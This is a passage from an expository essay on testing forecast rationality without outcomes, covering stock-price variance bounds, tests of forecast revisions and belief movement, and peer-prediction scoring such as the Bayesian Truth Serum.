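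West himself points out a gap in this test. The test works if the yearly change in dividends is stable in dollars. If the percentage change is stable instead, as in Kleidon's simulations, the variance on the economist's side of the inequality does not exist.

### Merton's share without dividends

Merton conceded that the tests of Mankiw and colleagues were unbiased. But he objected that a test can be right on average and still be useless on any one history, and he illustrated this with a share that pays no dividend until some distant date T.

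The price of this share grows at the required return r, plus random percentage shocks, and investors are rational. The test needs a p*, and with no dividends to add up, the market price at T has to serve as the answer:

p*(t) = e^(−r(T − t)) p(T)

Scoring a judgment against a stand-in for the true answer, as this test does, is called proxy resolution. Here the stand-in is the market's own final price, p(T). Every value of p* is p(T) discounted by a different amount, so the test compares a century of forecasts with a single outcome.

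Merton set the naive forecast at zero, which the method allows. Under the second inequality, the average square of p* should then exceed that of p. He confirmed that it does in expectation and that the expected gap grows as T moves further away, but the gap's standard deviation grows faster. The squared price, on which both statistics depend, gives some idea of how much faster. Over a long period, the ratio of its expected value to its standard deviation falls like e^(−2σ²T), where σ² is now the yearly variance of the price shocks. With Merton's estimate of 0.0416 for the American market, the standard deviation of the squared price after a hundred years is about 4,000 times its expected value.

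The expected values in Merton's example depend on a few histories in which the share price rises enormously, and an economist who has only one history will almost certainly not have one of those. Similarly, a lottery ticket that pays a million dollars once in a hundred thousand draws is worth $10 on average, but almost anyone who buys a hundred tickets will see an average payout of zero.

Dividing one average by the other does not help. Merton showed that over a long period the expected ratio of the price's average square to that of p* is above 1, whatever the required return and the size of the shocks. A ratio above 1 looks like excess volatility. For the first inequality, the corresponding ratio violates the inequality unless investors require a real return of about 10 percent a year.

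It is less clear how much of this applies to real shares. Merton could not fully solve the case with dividends, though he gave reasons to expect the same problem. The example is extreme, since the end value hardly affects Shiller's p* for the 1870s. But p* for 1900 and p* for 1901 still depend on nearly the same dividends, so even the long American record contains far fewer separate outcomes than years.

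Merton also worried about repeated tests of the same history. Some 3,000 students had taken his finance courses. If each had tossed a coin until it came up tails, there is a better than even chance that at least one would have thrown twelve or more heads in a row. A researcher who heard only about that student would calculate the chance as 0.00025 and conclude that the student had a talent for tossing heads. By 1985, economists had run many tests on the same share prices, and journals preferred surprising results. Merton thought the reported significance was probably too high on both sides of the debate.

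Merton concluded that the verdict on market rationality "will turn on how we model uncertainty". American share returns fluctuated almost three times as much from 1930 to 1934 as they did on average in the late 1920s and the few decades after 1934. Merton wrote that share prices in those years cannot have been based on the companies' prospects if well-informed people at the time expected profits to return fairly soon to their historical average. But the same prices are consistent with a rational market if those people thought profits might never return to that average.

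### What the graph could not show

Many readers knew Shiller's work more from a graph than from the inequalities. The graph shows a jagged line of prices crossing a smooth line of p*, and at a glance the prices seem plainly to break the bound. Shiller recalls that the graph became the centerpiece of the paper, judging by the attention people gave it.

Kleidon had objected that the eye picks up the wrong kind of variation, and Engel (2004), in *Some New Variance Bounds for Asset Prices*, turned the point into a theorem. For changes from one year to the next, the inequality runs the other way:

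var(pₜ − pₜ₋₁) ≥ var(p*ₜ − p*ₜ₋₁)

Engel proved this both for stationary dividends and for dividends that behave like company B's. The coin game shows why. If both tosses are going to come up heads, the payout is $20 from the start, and p* never changes. A rational forecast of it rises from $10 to $15 to $20, because the forecaster learns the result of each toss only when it happens.

With shares, p* does change a little each year, as one dividend drops out of the sum and the rest come a year closer. In Shiller's notation, p*ₜ₋₁ = γ(p*ₜ + dₜ₋₁). Investors at t − 1 know that year's dividend, so if they misjudge p*ₜ by some amount, they misjudge p*ₜ₋₁ by γ times the same amount. The two errors nearly cancel when one subtracts one year from the next. What remains has a variance equal to that of the price surprise multiplied by

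(1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

With Shiller's γ of 0.954, this is 2.4 percent. If yearly changes are almost entirely unpredictable, the standard deviation of yearly changes should therefore be about six and a half times as large for a perfectly rational price as for p*.

This is consistent with the original bound. Over a long enough period, a stationary p* varies more around its average than the price does, but it moves slowly, so a graph of one century mostly shows the year-to-year changes. The reversal is also guaranteed only for changes over short periods. If dividends vary independently from year to year, it fails for changes measured over three years or more. Engel still thought prices were too volatile for an efficient market, because of the tests by West and by Mankiw and colleagues.

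### Where the argument came to rest

By 1988 West could compare about a dozen studies. Those that allowed for dividends like company B's typically found violations about a tenth the size of the original ones, but still large. A few found none, and West checked whether those could have detected a problem. He simulated markets in which temporary fads, with a half-life of nearly four years, caused 57 percent of the variance in yearly price changes. One of Kleidon's tests compares the growth of prices with the growth of p*, and real prices pass it over one year. It flagged only 6 of 1,000 simulated markets, so passing it is very weak evidence that a market is free of such fads.

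Mankiw, Romer and Shapiro moved the other way in *Stock Market Forecastability and Volatility* (1991), where they used statistical methods designed to avoid the problems of the earlier tests and rejected market efficiency only marginally. In *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So* (2021), Anghel and Caraiani closely reproduced Shiller's results for the Standard and Poor's index and extended the analysis to 1963 to 2018. Excess volatility was still strong in those years, though a third smaller than in Shiller's period. Because they revisited Shiller's analysis, the objections to it also apply to their figure.

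Economists came to disagree more about what to call the swings than about their size. In *Volatility Tests and Efficient Markets*, Cochrane (1991) proved that the volatility tests are exactly equivalent to regressions that forecast returns from the price-dividend ratio. If prices swing more than dividends justify, high prices must tend to be followed by low returns. Shiller cites a study of postwar data by John Campbell and John Ammer, who split unexpected share returns into news about dividends and news about future returns. The unexpected returns had a standard deviation two to three times that of the news about dividends, and the swings came mostly from changes in predicted returns.

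This pattern has two possible explanations, and the joint-hypothesis problem has persisted as the difficulty of choosing between them. Investors may have accepted low returns in good times and demanded high ones in bad times, when losses would hurt more. In that case the discount rate varies, and the price may be rational. Or investors may have been too optimistic in good times and too pessimistic in bad ones, which caused the low and high returns.

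Eugene Fama and Shiller shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Lars Hansen, and took opposite sides of this question in their lectures. Fama restated the joint-hypothesis problem. Nobody can test whether a market is efficient without a model of the returns investors require, so a failed test may always be the fault of the model. Shiller had tried such models, using market interest rates to set the discount rate in one and consumption in another. The consumption model assumed that people value an extra dollar more when they are spending less, but the p* it produced did not resemble actual prices either.

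Shiller preferred to attribute the swings to the changing moods of ordinary investors. In his account, professionals know better but hold back because those moods could turn against them. Few professionals dominate the market, because getting rich that way takes many years, and by then they are old or have lost interest. Daily price changes in such a market would be almost unpredictable, as the efficient-market theory says, even if moods drove all the large movements. Shiller said he stopped answering critics of his variance tests when there were too many of them, and left the outcome of the dispute to the profession.

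Varying discount rates are not the only way to defend the prices. Barsky and De Long (1992), in *Why Does the Stock Market Fluctuate?*, kept the rate fixed and let investors be unsure how fast dividends would grow in the long run. If dividends grow at a steady rate g, a share is worth

p = d/(r − g)

The difference r − g is small, about 0.04, so small changes in expected growth have large effects on prices. A share that pays $1 a year is worth $25 at that figure, but $33 if investors raise their estimate of growth by one percentage point. Barsky and De Long showed that the long swings in American stock prices roughly match what an investor would have paid by projecting a long average of past dividend growth into the future. Such an investor could reasonably worry that the growth rate itself might shift. In one version of their calculation, shifts in long-run growth account for only about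 a thousandth of the variance in yearly dividend changes. Nobody could have detected or ruled out shifts that small with a century of data.

The same behavior could come from people learning sensibly from little information, or from people naively expecting the past to continue. Barsky and De Long were "not sure that the difference between these two interpretations is testable".

To accuse a forecaster of changing their mind too much, an evaluator needs a figure for how much there was to learn. Shiller based his on a hundred years of dividends and the assumption that dividends would return to trend. His critics could dispute only the assumption. If a language model keeps revising its estimate of a new technology's effects by 2100, the evaluator has no record of earlier outcomes and would have to assume the whole figure.

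## 1987 to 2021: tests that need only the sequence of forecasts

Every test in the stock-price dispute needed data on dividends, and many of the arguments were about dividends that companies had not yet paid. An evaluator needs no data on the outcome if a forecaster has forecast the same event more than once. Suppose an economist forecasts December's inflation every month from January. The evaluator compares each forecast with the earlier ones and may find a fault in July, long before anyone knows the December figure.

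### Revisions that nobody should be able to predict

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this comparison into a test. Write fₜ for the forecast of one fixed event at time t, and call the change from one forecast to the next a revision. By the martingale property, a rational forecaster's successive revisions must be uncorrelated:

cov(fₜ₊₁ − fₜ, fₜ − fₜ₋₁) = 0

Nordhaus called this weak efficiency because it tests only whether forecasters used the information in their own past forecasts. Suppose bad news in May should lower a growth forecast from 3 percent to 1, but a cautious economist cuts it to 2 in May and to 1 in June. Anyone who had noticed this habit could have predicted June's cut from May's.

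Nordhaus ran 51 tests of whether successive revisions to a forecast were correlated, using forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. The correlation was positive in 50 of them, whereas rational forecasters would have produced positive and negative correlations about equally often. These forecasters were changing their minds too slowly, the opposite of the fault Shiller saw in share prices.

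Forecasters may revise their published forecasts slowly even when they update their beliefs quickly. Goodwin and Tian (2017), in *A State Space Approach to Evaluate Multi-horizon Forecasts*, recall that Nordhaus also considered forecasters who want a reputation for stable forecasts. Such a forecaster might believe 1 percent but publish 2 percent, so the fault is dishonest reporting.

An average of several people's forecasts can also fail the test even when each person is rational. If one economist hears bad news in May and another hears the same news in June, their average falls in both months. This matters for an earlier paper by Nordhaus and Durlauf, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, because the roughly 1,200 forecast adjustments it examined from 1978 to 1982 included those of a consensus forecast as well as those of four major forecasters.

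Forecasters may revise their forecast of any one event only a few times, so Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, proposed pooling the revisions for many events to make the test more powerful. Forecasts can also be tested by betting. An evaluator who could trade at the forecaster's probabilities, and could predict that one of them would rise, could profit by buying now and selling later. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2025) models the testing of evolving beliefs as betting.

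### Early forecasts and late ones

Temperature forecasts made a day ahead should vary more from day to day than forecasts made a year ahead for the same dates, because the day-ahead forecaster can use current weather conditions. The year-ahead forecaster knows little beyond the season and should stay close to the average for the date.

Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, built a set of tests on this idea. If an early and a late forecast of the same quantity are both rational, Shiller's variance bound applies to them, with the late forecast in the place of p*:

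var(early forecast) ≤ var(late forecast)

The outcome has dropped out. The table lists this bound with four related ones.

| Quantity | As the event comes closer, it should | Needs the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error of the forecast | fall or stay the same | Yes |
| Covariance of the forecast with the outcome | rise or stay the same | Yes |
| Variance of the forecast | rise or stay the same | No |
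| Average squared gap between the forecast and the last forecast | fall or stay the same | No |
| Covariance of the forecast with the last forecast | rise or stay the same | No |

Another bound limits the variance of a revision to twice its covariance with the outcome. Here too, an evaluator can use the last forecast as a proxy resolution in place of the outcome. This is valid because the evaluator assumes the forecasts are rational and looks for a contradiction. Under that assumption, the last forecast is the best available estimate of the outcome, and earlier forecasts should relate to it as they would to the outcome.

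Patton and Timmermann wanted such tests partly because economic statistics are uncertain. Statistical offices publish a first figure for economic growth and may revise it long afterward, so it is unclear which figure a forecaster was trying to predict. Several of the tests also avoid the old dispute about stationarity. If the evaluator groups forecasts by the event they predict, the bounds hold even when the economy's volatility changes over time.

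They also proposed checking all the revisions together by regressing the outcome, or the last forecast, on the earliest forecast and each revision since. For rational forecasts, the intercept is 0 and every slope is 1. A slope of 1.5 on one revision would mean that the forecasters had made that revision only two-thirds as large as it should have been.

The paper applies the tests to forecasts of economic growth and two measures of inflation from the Greenbook, which the Federal Reserve's staff prepares. The conventional test, which compares forecasts with outcomes at a single horizon, often found no departures from rationality, but the new variance bounds and the regression did. The forecasts violated only some of the bounds, however, and Goodwin and Tian argue that such a mixed result does little to identify what is wrong with the forecasts.

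*Backtesting Value-at-Risk Using Forecasts for Multiple Horizons* (Hoogerheide, Ravazzolo and van Dijk, 2011) is a comment on the regression. Patton and Timmermann had set aside the errors forecasters make when they estimate a model from limited data. Hoogerheide and colleagues simulated a forecaster who uses the right kind of model, in which each value depends on the one before, but estimates its coefficients from 1,000 observations. The regression rejected this forecaster in 11.6 percent of simulations, when it should have done so in 5 percent.

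The remedy is to simulate many data sets from the forecaster's model, estimate the model again on each, and see how large the test statistic gets when the model is correct. With a threshold set this way, the rejection rate was 4.6 percent. This requires a copy of the forecaster's model, so an evaluator can't use it for most human judgment.

Hoogerheide and colleagues saw a use for a test without outcomes in banking. Banks estimate their Value-at-Risk, the loss they should exceed on only, say, 5 percent of days, and nobody observes its true value even afterward. In another simulation, each value also depended on the one two steps back, which the forecaster's model left out. When that earlier value had a weight of 0.2, the corrected regression detected the omission 93 percent of the time. Standard tests, which count how often actual losses exceed the estimate, detected it only 8 to 11 percent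 of the time. But the regression would have missed a bad misjudgment of the size of the random shocks, because the forecaster's estimate of that size does not affect its result. The standard tests can detect that error.

Comparing forecasts with one another cannot show that they are about the real world. Patton and Timmermann point out that someone could invent a series unrelated to the economy, forecast it well, and pass the tests. Less extreme cases are more likely in practice. Goodwin and Tian show that forecasts can contain errors unrelated to the target and still, under certain conditions, satisfy every bound. They found such errors in temperature forecasts for Melbourne, along with the ordinary errors that come from not knowing the future.

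### How much there was to learn

These bounds suit a series of repeated forecasts, such as forecasts of quarterly inflation. Answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions don't form such a series. For those answers, Augenblick and Rabin found a way to use the forecasts themselves to measure how much there was to learn.

If a forecaster gives an event a probability π, the variance of the outcome, by the forecaster's own lights, is π(1 − π). This is largest, at 0.25, when π is 0.5, and zero when the forecaster is certain. Augenblick and Rabin call it uncertainty. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief:

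movement = Σ (πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)²

uncertainty reduction = π₀(1 − π₀) − π_T(1 − π_T)

Here π₀ is the first belief and π_T the last. For a rational forecaster, the two are equal in expectation. To see why, take a single change from π to π′ and subtract the uncertainty reduction from the movement:

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

The forecaster knows π before the news arrives, so the factor 2π − 1 is fixed. By the martingale property, the expected value of π′ is π, so the expected value of the right-hand side is zero. The same is true for every later change, so the expected value of the sum is also zero. This result does not depend on what the news is about or how it arrives.

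Suppose a forecaster's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.4, then to 0.7.

| Change | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Whole path | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The forecaster moved a great deal and ended up almost as uncertain as before, but a rational forecaster could have taken the same path. Suppose that at 0.8 the forecaster expected news that had a two-in-three chance of raising the probability to 1 and would otherwise lower it to 0.4. Weighted by their chances, those outcomes average 0.8, as they should. The fall to 0.4 produces 0.24 more movement than uncertainty reduction, while the rise to 1 would have produced 0.12 less movement than uncertainty reduction. Since the rise is twice as likely, these differences cancel out on average, but an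 evaluator with a single path sees only one of them.

A single path can be strong evidence that a forecaster is not rational if it moves enough. For a question that starts at 0.5 and eventually resolves, uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0, so expected movement is 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster has at most a 5 percent chance of total movement above 2.69, and they estimate numerically that the true limit is nearer 1.31. The path in the table would have total movement of 0.43 if the event then happened and 0.83 if it did not, both below the limit.

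However, little movement in a single sequence of forecasts doesn't show that the forecaster is irrational. Suppose a candidate will win unless they make a gaffe, and there is a small chance of one on each of a hundred days. If the candidate starts with a 50 percent chance of winning and makes no gaffe, an observer's belief that they will win rises to certainty in tiny steps, with a total movement of about 0.003. If the candidate does make a gaffe, that belief drops to zero at once, and movement averages about 0.5 across such campaigns. An evaluator needs many campaigns to see both outcomes.

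The test is therefore whether the difference, averaged over many changes of belief, is further from zero than chance would explain. The changes can come from unrelated questions. A positive average means excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only for data with a total movement of at least 3, because a large collection of tiny changes, like those of the campaigns without a gaffe, can make the result misleading.

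The test works for probabilities because they have a fixed scale. A rational forecaster would be extremely unlikely to give a probability that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. But if the forecast is the expected value of something that might turn out to be ten billion or minus ten billion, a rational forecaster could produce the same movements almost every time, because each small move would be balanced by a tiny chance of a vast one in the other direction. Tests of share prices had this problem because nobody could agree how much dividends might change. For a numerical forecast, the evaluator must also ask the forecaster how uncertain they are. A rational forecaster's expected movement then equals the expected fall in the variance they report.

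### Which mistakes cause excess movement

The product (2π − 1)(π − π′) is positive when a belief moves back toward 0.5 and negative when it moves away, so excess movement measures a tendency to return to uncertainty. People who give too little weight to what they already knew (base-rate neglect) have this tendency. So do people who overreact to news, because news that contradicts a confident belief moves it furthest.

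Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who receive twenty clues, each correct 75 percent of the time, and then learn the answer. On average, a rational person's movement equals their uncertainty reduction, so the ratio of the two is 1. The ratio was 1.27 for people who treated each clue as 25 percent stronger than it was, measured in log-odds, and 0.73 for people who treated it as 25 percent weaker. It was 2.44 for people who discounted their earlier log-odds by 25 percent at every step.

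They also compared their movement test with Nordhaus's approach of correlating successive revisions. Given a hundred sequences of beliefs from someone who discounted past evidence by only 5 percent, the movement test detected the error 70 percent of the time and the correlation 24 percent. The correlation is probably better at detecting people who overreact and correct themselves at the next step.

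Calibration tests can miss these faults. For example, a forecaster who remembers only the latest clue might always say 75 or 25 percent. Events to which they give 75 percent happen 75 percent of the time, so they are perfectly calibrated. But they keep changing their mind as long as clues arrive and never become more certain.

### Volunteers, an algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large collections of probabilities. A ratio above 1 means too much movement.

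| Who or what gave the probabilities | Probabilities | Events | Movement ÷ uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world politics, 2011–2014 | 593,218 | 291 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs baseball algorithm, 2006–2010 | 926,083 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Betfair betting market, 2006–2014 | 7,422,530 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The 3,408 volunteers' forecasts moved 20 percent too much. The forecasts were not independent, because the volunteers were reading the same news, but the excess was still more than four standard errors from zero after allowing for this. Random reporting errors also add movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole excess.

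Among volunteers who gave more forecasts than average, those with more excess movement in the first half of a year also tended to have more in the second half (correlation 0.71).

Most volunteers did not record the final outcome, so Augenblick and Rabin had added it to each volunteer's sequence. When they left it out, the ratio rose to 1.32. They could therefore have found the fault without knowing how any question turned out.

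Fangraphs is a baseball website whose algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, based on how often teams in similar situations won in the past. When a San Diego player hit a home run to tie a game in 2008, his team's estimated chance rose from 26.8 to 59.6 percent. But even with such jumps, the algorithm's forecasts moved 7 percent too little, possibly because baseball had changed. If teams with a certain lead used to win 90 percent of the time and now always win, the forecast for those teams will start at 90 percent and rise to 100 every time.

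Betfair's prices nearly passed. The excess fell from 4.6 to 1.2 percent when Augenblick and Rabin dropped very small trades, although it was still 16 percent for American football. Prices overreacted early in a game and underreacted late, and these errors offset each other in the near-perfect average. A price represents a belief only under further assumptions about the traders, so the joint-hypothesis problem applies here too.

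### Weak news and strong news

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler suspected that the cause was people misjudging how informative news is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), they first tested this in an experiment where they controlled the news.

Such experiments traditionally use two bags of colored chips, for example one that is 60 percent red and one that is 60 percent blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws a chip. If the chip is red, a rational person's belief that it came from the mostly red bag rises from 50 to 60 percent. Augenblick and colleagues used a version of this design with 500 people and 16 strengths of evidence.

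People overreacted to evidence that should have moved them to anything below 60 percent, and underreacted to evidence that should have moved them to 67 percent or more. The switch came at about 64. A simple curve fits the results. If S is the true strength of the evidence in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the correct new belief, people on average treat it as

0.88 × S^0.76

Under this formula, evidence that should take someone from 50 to 51 percent takes them to about 52, as if it were nearly twice as strong, but evidence that should take them to 90 percent takes them only to 83. The paper attributes both errors to imprecise perception, in which people who are unsure how strong a clue is guess a strength closer to the middle. As support, it reports that people with lower scores on a reasoning test made both errors more, and people with more practice in the experiment made both less.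 It grants that other psychological mechanisms could produce the same curve.

Earlier researchers had concluded that underreaction was by far the more common error. The survey that reached this conclusion covers more than 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers with this kind of evidence. None of the conditions used evidence weaker than 60 percent, so researchers had hardly tested the range where overreaction occurs.

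Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the correct response to each piece of news, so Augenblick and colleagues used the movement test. They used the time left until an event as a rough measure of the strength of the news, because today's news is weak evidence of where share prices will be in three months but strong evidence of where they will be tomorrow. If people overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news, as the experiment suggests, their forecasts should move too much early on and too little near the end.

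They found this pattern in more than 5 million sports bets and 4 million daily prices of options on the Standard and Poor's 500 index, from which they inferred the market's probabilities. Months before an option expired, the implied probabilities went back and forth while uncertainty hardly fell. In the last two weeks, movement was no greater than uncertainty reduction. A regression of movement on uncertainty reduction should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. In both markets, the intercept was above 0 and the slope below 1.

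This may reconcile two findings about share prices. The market as a whole is too volatile, as Shiller argued, but individual shares keep drifting in the same direction after companies announce their earnings, as though investors had underreacted. Earnings announcements are strong news, while most of the news that moves the market from day to day is weak. If the pattern extends to questions about the distant future, where nearly all news is weak, forecasters should be most prone to overreact on those questions, which are also the hardest to score.

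### Ignorance that passes and rationality that fails

A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question and never revises passes all these tests. Their revisions, movement and uncertainty reduction are all zero, as is the variance of their forecasts at every horizon. Adding the outcomes doesn't expose them in the movement test, because going from 0.5 to either 0 or 1 produces 0.25 of movement and removes 0.25 of uncertainty. The minimum of 3 for total movement helps only with unresolved questions. This forecaster never reaches the minimum on those questions, so the evaluator has no grounds for a verdict and should not report a pass.

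The movement test cannot detect a mistake in a change that starts from 0.5, because the factor 2π − 1 is then zero. If a forecaster starts every question at 0.5, always moves to 0.75 and stops there, the change is predictable, but the test does not detect the fault. The average change reveals it, because it is 0.25 and should be zero.

People who miss or ignore some of the news also pass the test. Augenblick and Rabin think this is sometimes an advantage, because a person who did not see a report is uninformed but not irrational. But an evaluator choosing an adviser may care little whether the adviser is uninformed or irrational.

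A forecaster can also update perfectly and still fail the test because their starting beliefs are wrong. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.8 to each of many events, half of which happen, and hears nothing before the outcome. The movement is 0.04 when an event happens and 0.64 when it does not. The average is 0.34, more than twice the uncertainty that the outcome removes, which is 0.16. The forecaster has made no mistake in updating, since anyone who learns the outcome should move to 0 or 1. Underconfident starting beliefs produce too little movement. If the forecaster says 0.6 and the events happen 80 percent of the time, average movement is 0.20, against an uncertainty reduction of 0.24.

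The movement test thus checks starting beliefs and updating together, but it misses many wrong starting beliefs. In one simulation, people started at 0.6 when they should have started at 0.5, then updated correctly on a series of clues. With a hundred sequences, the movement test rejected them 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than it would reject a faultless forecaster, while a check for average drift in one direction rejected them 52 percent of the time.

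### What rationality requires when only beliefs are visible

Whether any pattern of beliefs can prove a person irrational depends on what that person was entitled to expect. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, asked what can still be tested if the evaluator assumes nothing about that. In the paper's setting, which favors the evaluator, a very large group of people start with the same belief, each receives a separate piece of news, and the evaluator sees everyone's exact belief before and after. The group counts as rational if, under some set of expectations about the news, all of them applied the rules of probability correctly.

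Molavi proved that such expectations exist if and only if there is a constant c such that, for every possible event D,

average later belief in D ≤ c × starting belief in D

When there are finitely many possible answers, this only rules out people coming to believe something they had given no chance at all. If they began by giving every answer some chance, any later beliefs are consistent with rationality.

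The proof constructs the expectations, as in this example. Suppose everybody starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.9. This can satisfy the martingale property even though the whole group moved the same way. They may have thought there was a 5/9 chance of the news that came, which would justify 0.9, and a 4/9 chance of news that would refute the claim and take them to 0. Their expected forecast was then 5/9 × 0.9 + 4/9 × 0 = 0.5, where they started. The refutation never came, like the disasters that shareholders may have feared in the 1930s, so the group was wrong about what news to expect, even though it responded correctly to the news it received.

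Stricter assumptions give stricter tests. If we assume that people know how often each kind of news occurs, their average later belief must equal their starting belief, which is the condition the martingale tests use. Molavi also discusses an intermediate case, from Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv, in which people may misjudge how likely each kind of news is but expect only the kinds that actually occur. For a yes-or-no question, some people must then move up and others down, unless nobody moves. The group that all went to 0.9 would fail this test, but it would pass if even one person in a thousand had moved down.

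A later version, *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025), restates the condition as a requirement that the starting belief contain a "grain" of the average later belief. In the example, the starting 0.5 meets this requirement because it is a mixture of the later 0.9 and a belief of 0. When the possible answers have no upper or lower limit, the condition rules out later beliefs that give much more weight to extreme values than the starting belief did. In most other cases, Molavi doubts that anyone can test for rational updating using beliefs alone.

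The volunteers with 20 percent excess movement may therefore have reasoned correctly from a mistaken picture of how political news arrives. Their forecasts could still be improved. An evaluator who knows that certain people's probabilities tend to drift back toward 0.5 can move them closer to 0.5 in advance, whatever causes the drift. On unresolved questions, however, this correction only predicts what the forecasters will say next. If a whole group goes from 0.5 to 0.9 on question after question, the earlier and later forecasts cannot both be good, but the sequence doesn't show which are closer to the truth.

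## 2004 to 2017: scoring people against one another's answers

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if somebody learns the outcome. If nobody will, an evaluator can still compare a person's answer with other people's answers to the same question. Between 2004 and 2017, economists and computer scientists worked out how to base rewards on those answers. They wanted people to make an effort as well as report what they believed. In peer grading, for example, a student has little reason to read a classmate's essay if nobody will check the grade.

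The simplest scheme rewards agreement. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game that showed two players the same picture and gave them points when their labels matched. It was a cheap way to label pictures for AI systems. But as Lehmann points out, a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. When only agreement is rewarded, people guess the majority's answer and withhold their special knowledge.

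### Turning a report into a forecast

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it helps predict other respondents' answers, rather than by whether it agrees with them.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. A good product gives 85 percent of buyers a good experience, and a poor one gives 45 percent of buyers a good experience. Each buyer reports only "good" or "bad", and a website turns the report into a forecast of what another buyer will say. After a bad experience, the chance that the product is good falls from 50 to 21.4 percent, so the chance that the next buyer has a good experience is

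0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45 ≈ 0.54

After a good experience, the same calculation gives 0.71. Even a disappointed buyer should therefore expect the next one to be satisfied, and would hide the bad experience if the website rewarded agreement. Instead, the website uses each buyer's report to predict the other buyer's report. The buyer's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the other buyer reported. This is a proper scoring rule, and scores closer to zero are better. If a disappointed buyer reports "bad", the expected score is 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69. Reporting "good" gives 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75. The table shows all four cases, assuming that the other buyer is honest.

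| Buyer's experience | Expected score for reporting "good" | Expected score for reporting "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Bad | −0.75 | −0.69 |

The honest report does better in both rows. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being dishonest when everyone else is honest. Miller and colleagues add that the website can multiply all the scores by a constant to make forming an opinion worth the effort, or add a constant so that nobody takes a loss. Neither change weakens the incentive to be honest.

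Unfortunately, honesty is not the only equilibrium. Suppose every buyer says "good" without trying the product. The next report is then certain to be "good", so a buyer scores ln 0.71 = −0.34 for saying "good" and ln 0.54 = −0.62 for saying "bad", whatever their experience. No buyer gains by doing anything else, and each scores higher than under honesty, which averages −0.63. Every buyer saying "bad" is also an equilibrium, with a lower score of −0.78.

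Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that every peer-prediction method has such uninformative equilibria. If the other participants don't base their answers on the product, a participant has no reason to do so either. They write that "agents can only be rewarded for coordination, not for accuracy".

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

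The website in this example has to know how often good and poor products please their buyers. An evaluator who asks about the merit of an argument has no such figures. Drazen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) gets around this by asking each person two questions: what is your answer, and what share of people will give each answer? The score is

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

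Here k is the answer the person gave, x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave it, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (the nth root of the product of n predictions). yⱼ is the share the person predicted for answer j, and α is a positive weight that the evaluator chooses.

The first term, the information score, is positive for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30 percent endorse an answer and the geometric mean of the predictions is 20 percent, everyone who endorsed it gets ln(0.30/0.20) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If there are only two answers and everyone predicted a split of 20 to 80, the other 70 percent get ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. So a minority answer can score higher than a more popular one, which could not happen if the evaluator rewarded agreement.

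The second term scores the predictions and reaches its maximum of zero when a person predicts the shares exactly. With α = 1, a prediction of 20% and 80% scores −0.03 when the true shares are 30% and 70%.

The information score favors honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. In the earlier example, buyers with a good experience expect 71 percent of buyers to say "good", and those with a bad one expect 54 percent. In a large, honest crowd, the scores are as follows.

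| Product | Answer | Share giving it | Geometric mean prediction | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | "good" | 85% | 68% | 0.22 |
| Good | "bad" | 15% | 31% | −0.73 |
| Poor | "good" | 45% | 61% | −0.30 |
| Poor | "bad" | 55% | 37% | 0.38 |

A disappointed buyer thinks there is a 79 percent chance the product is poor, and so expects a score of 0.15 for saying "bad" and −0.19 for saying "good". A satisfied buyer expects 0.04 for "good" and −0.34 for "bad". If the buyers trust the method, they don't need to know the 85 and 45 percent figures to see that an honest answer has the higher expected score. The evaluator doesn't need to know these figures either.

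The method also needs a large crowd, because it compares predictions with the shares of people who gave each answer. Later versions work with as few as two or three people. The proof assumes that everyone started from the same beliefs and differs only in what they have since observed, but Lehmann notes that people in published data sets often seem to have started from very different beliefs.

Zhou and colleagues (2019) used the serum to score experts' predictions of long-term energy prices. The experts chose from seven ranges of price change. For oil in Australia, those who predicted a rise of either 11 to 25 percent or 51 percent or more got high scores, but those who chose the range in between, 26 to 50 percent, got a negative score. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the experts did not meet the method's assumptions.

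The serum also doesn't prevent uninformative answers. With α = 1, the group's scores add up to zero, so an honest group earns nothing on average. A group whose members all give the same answer, and predict that everyone will, also earns zero, with much less work.

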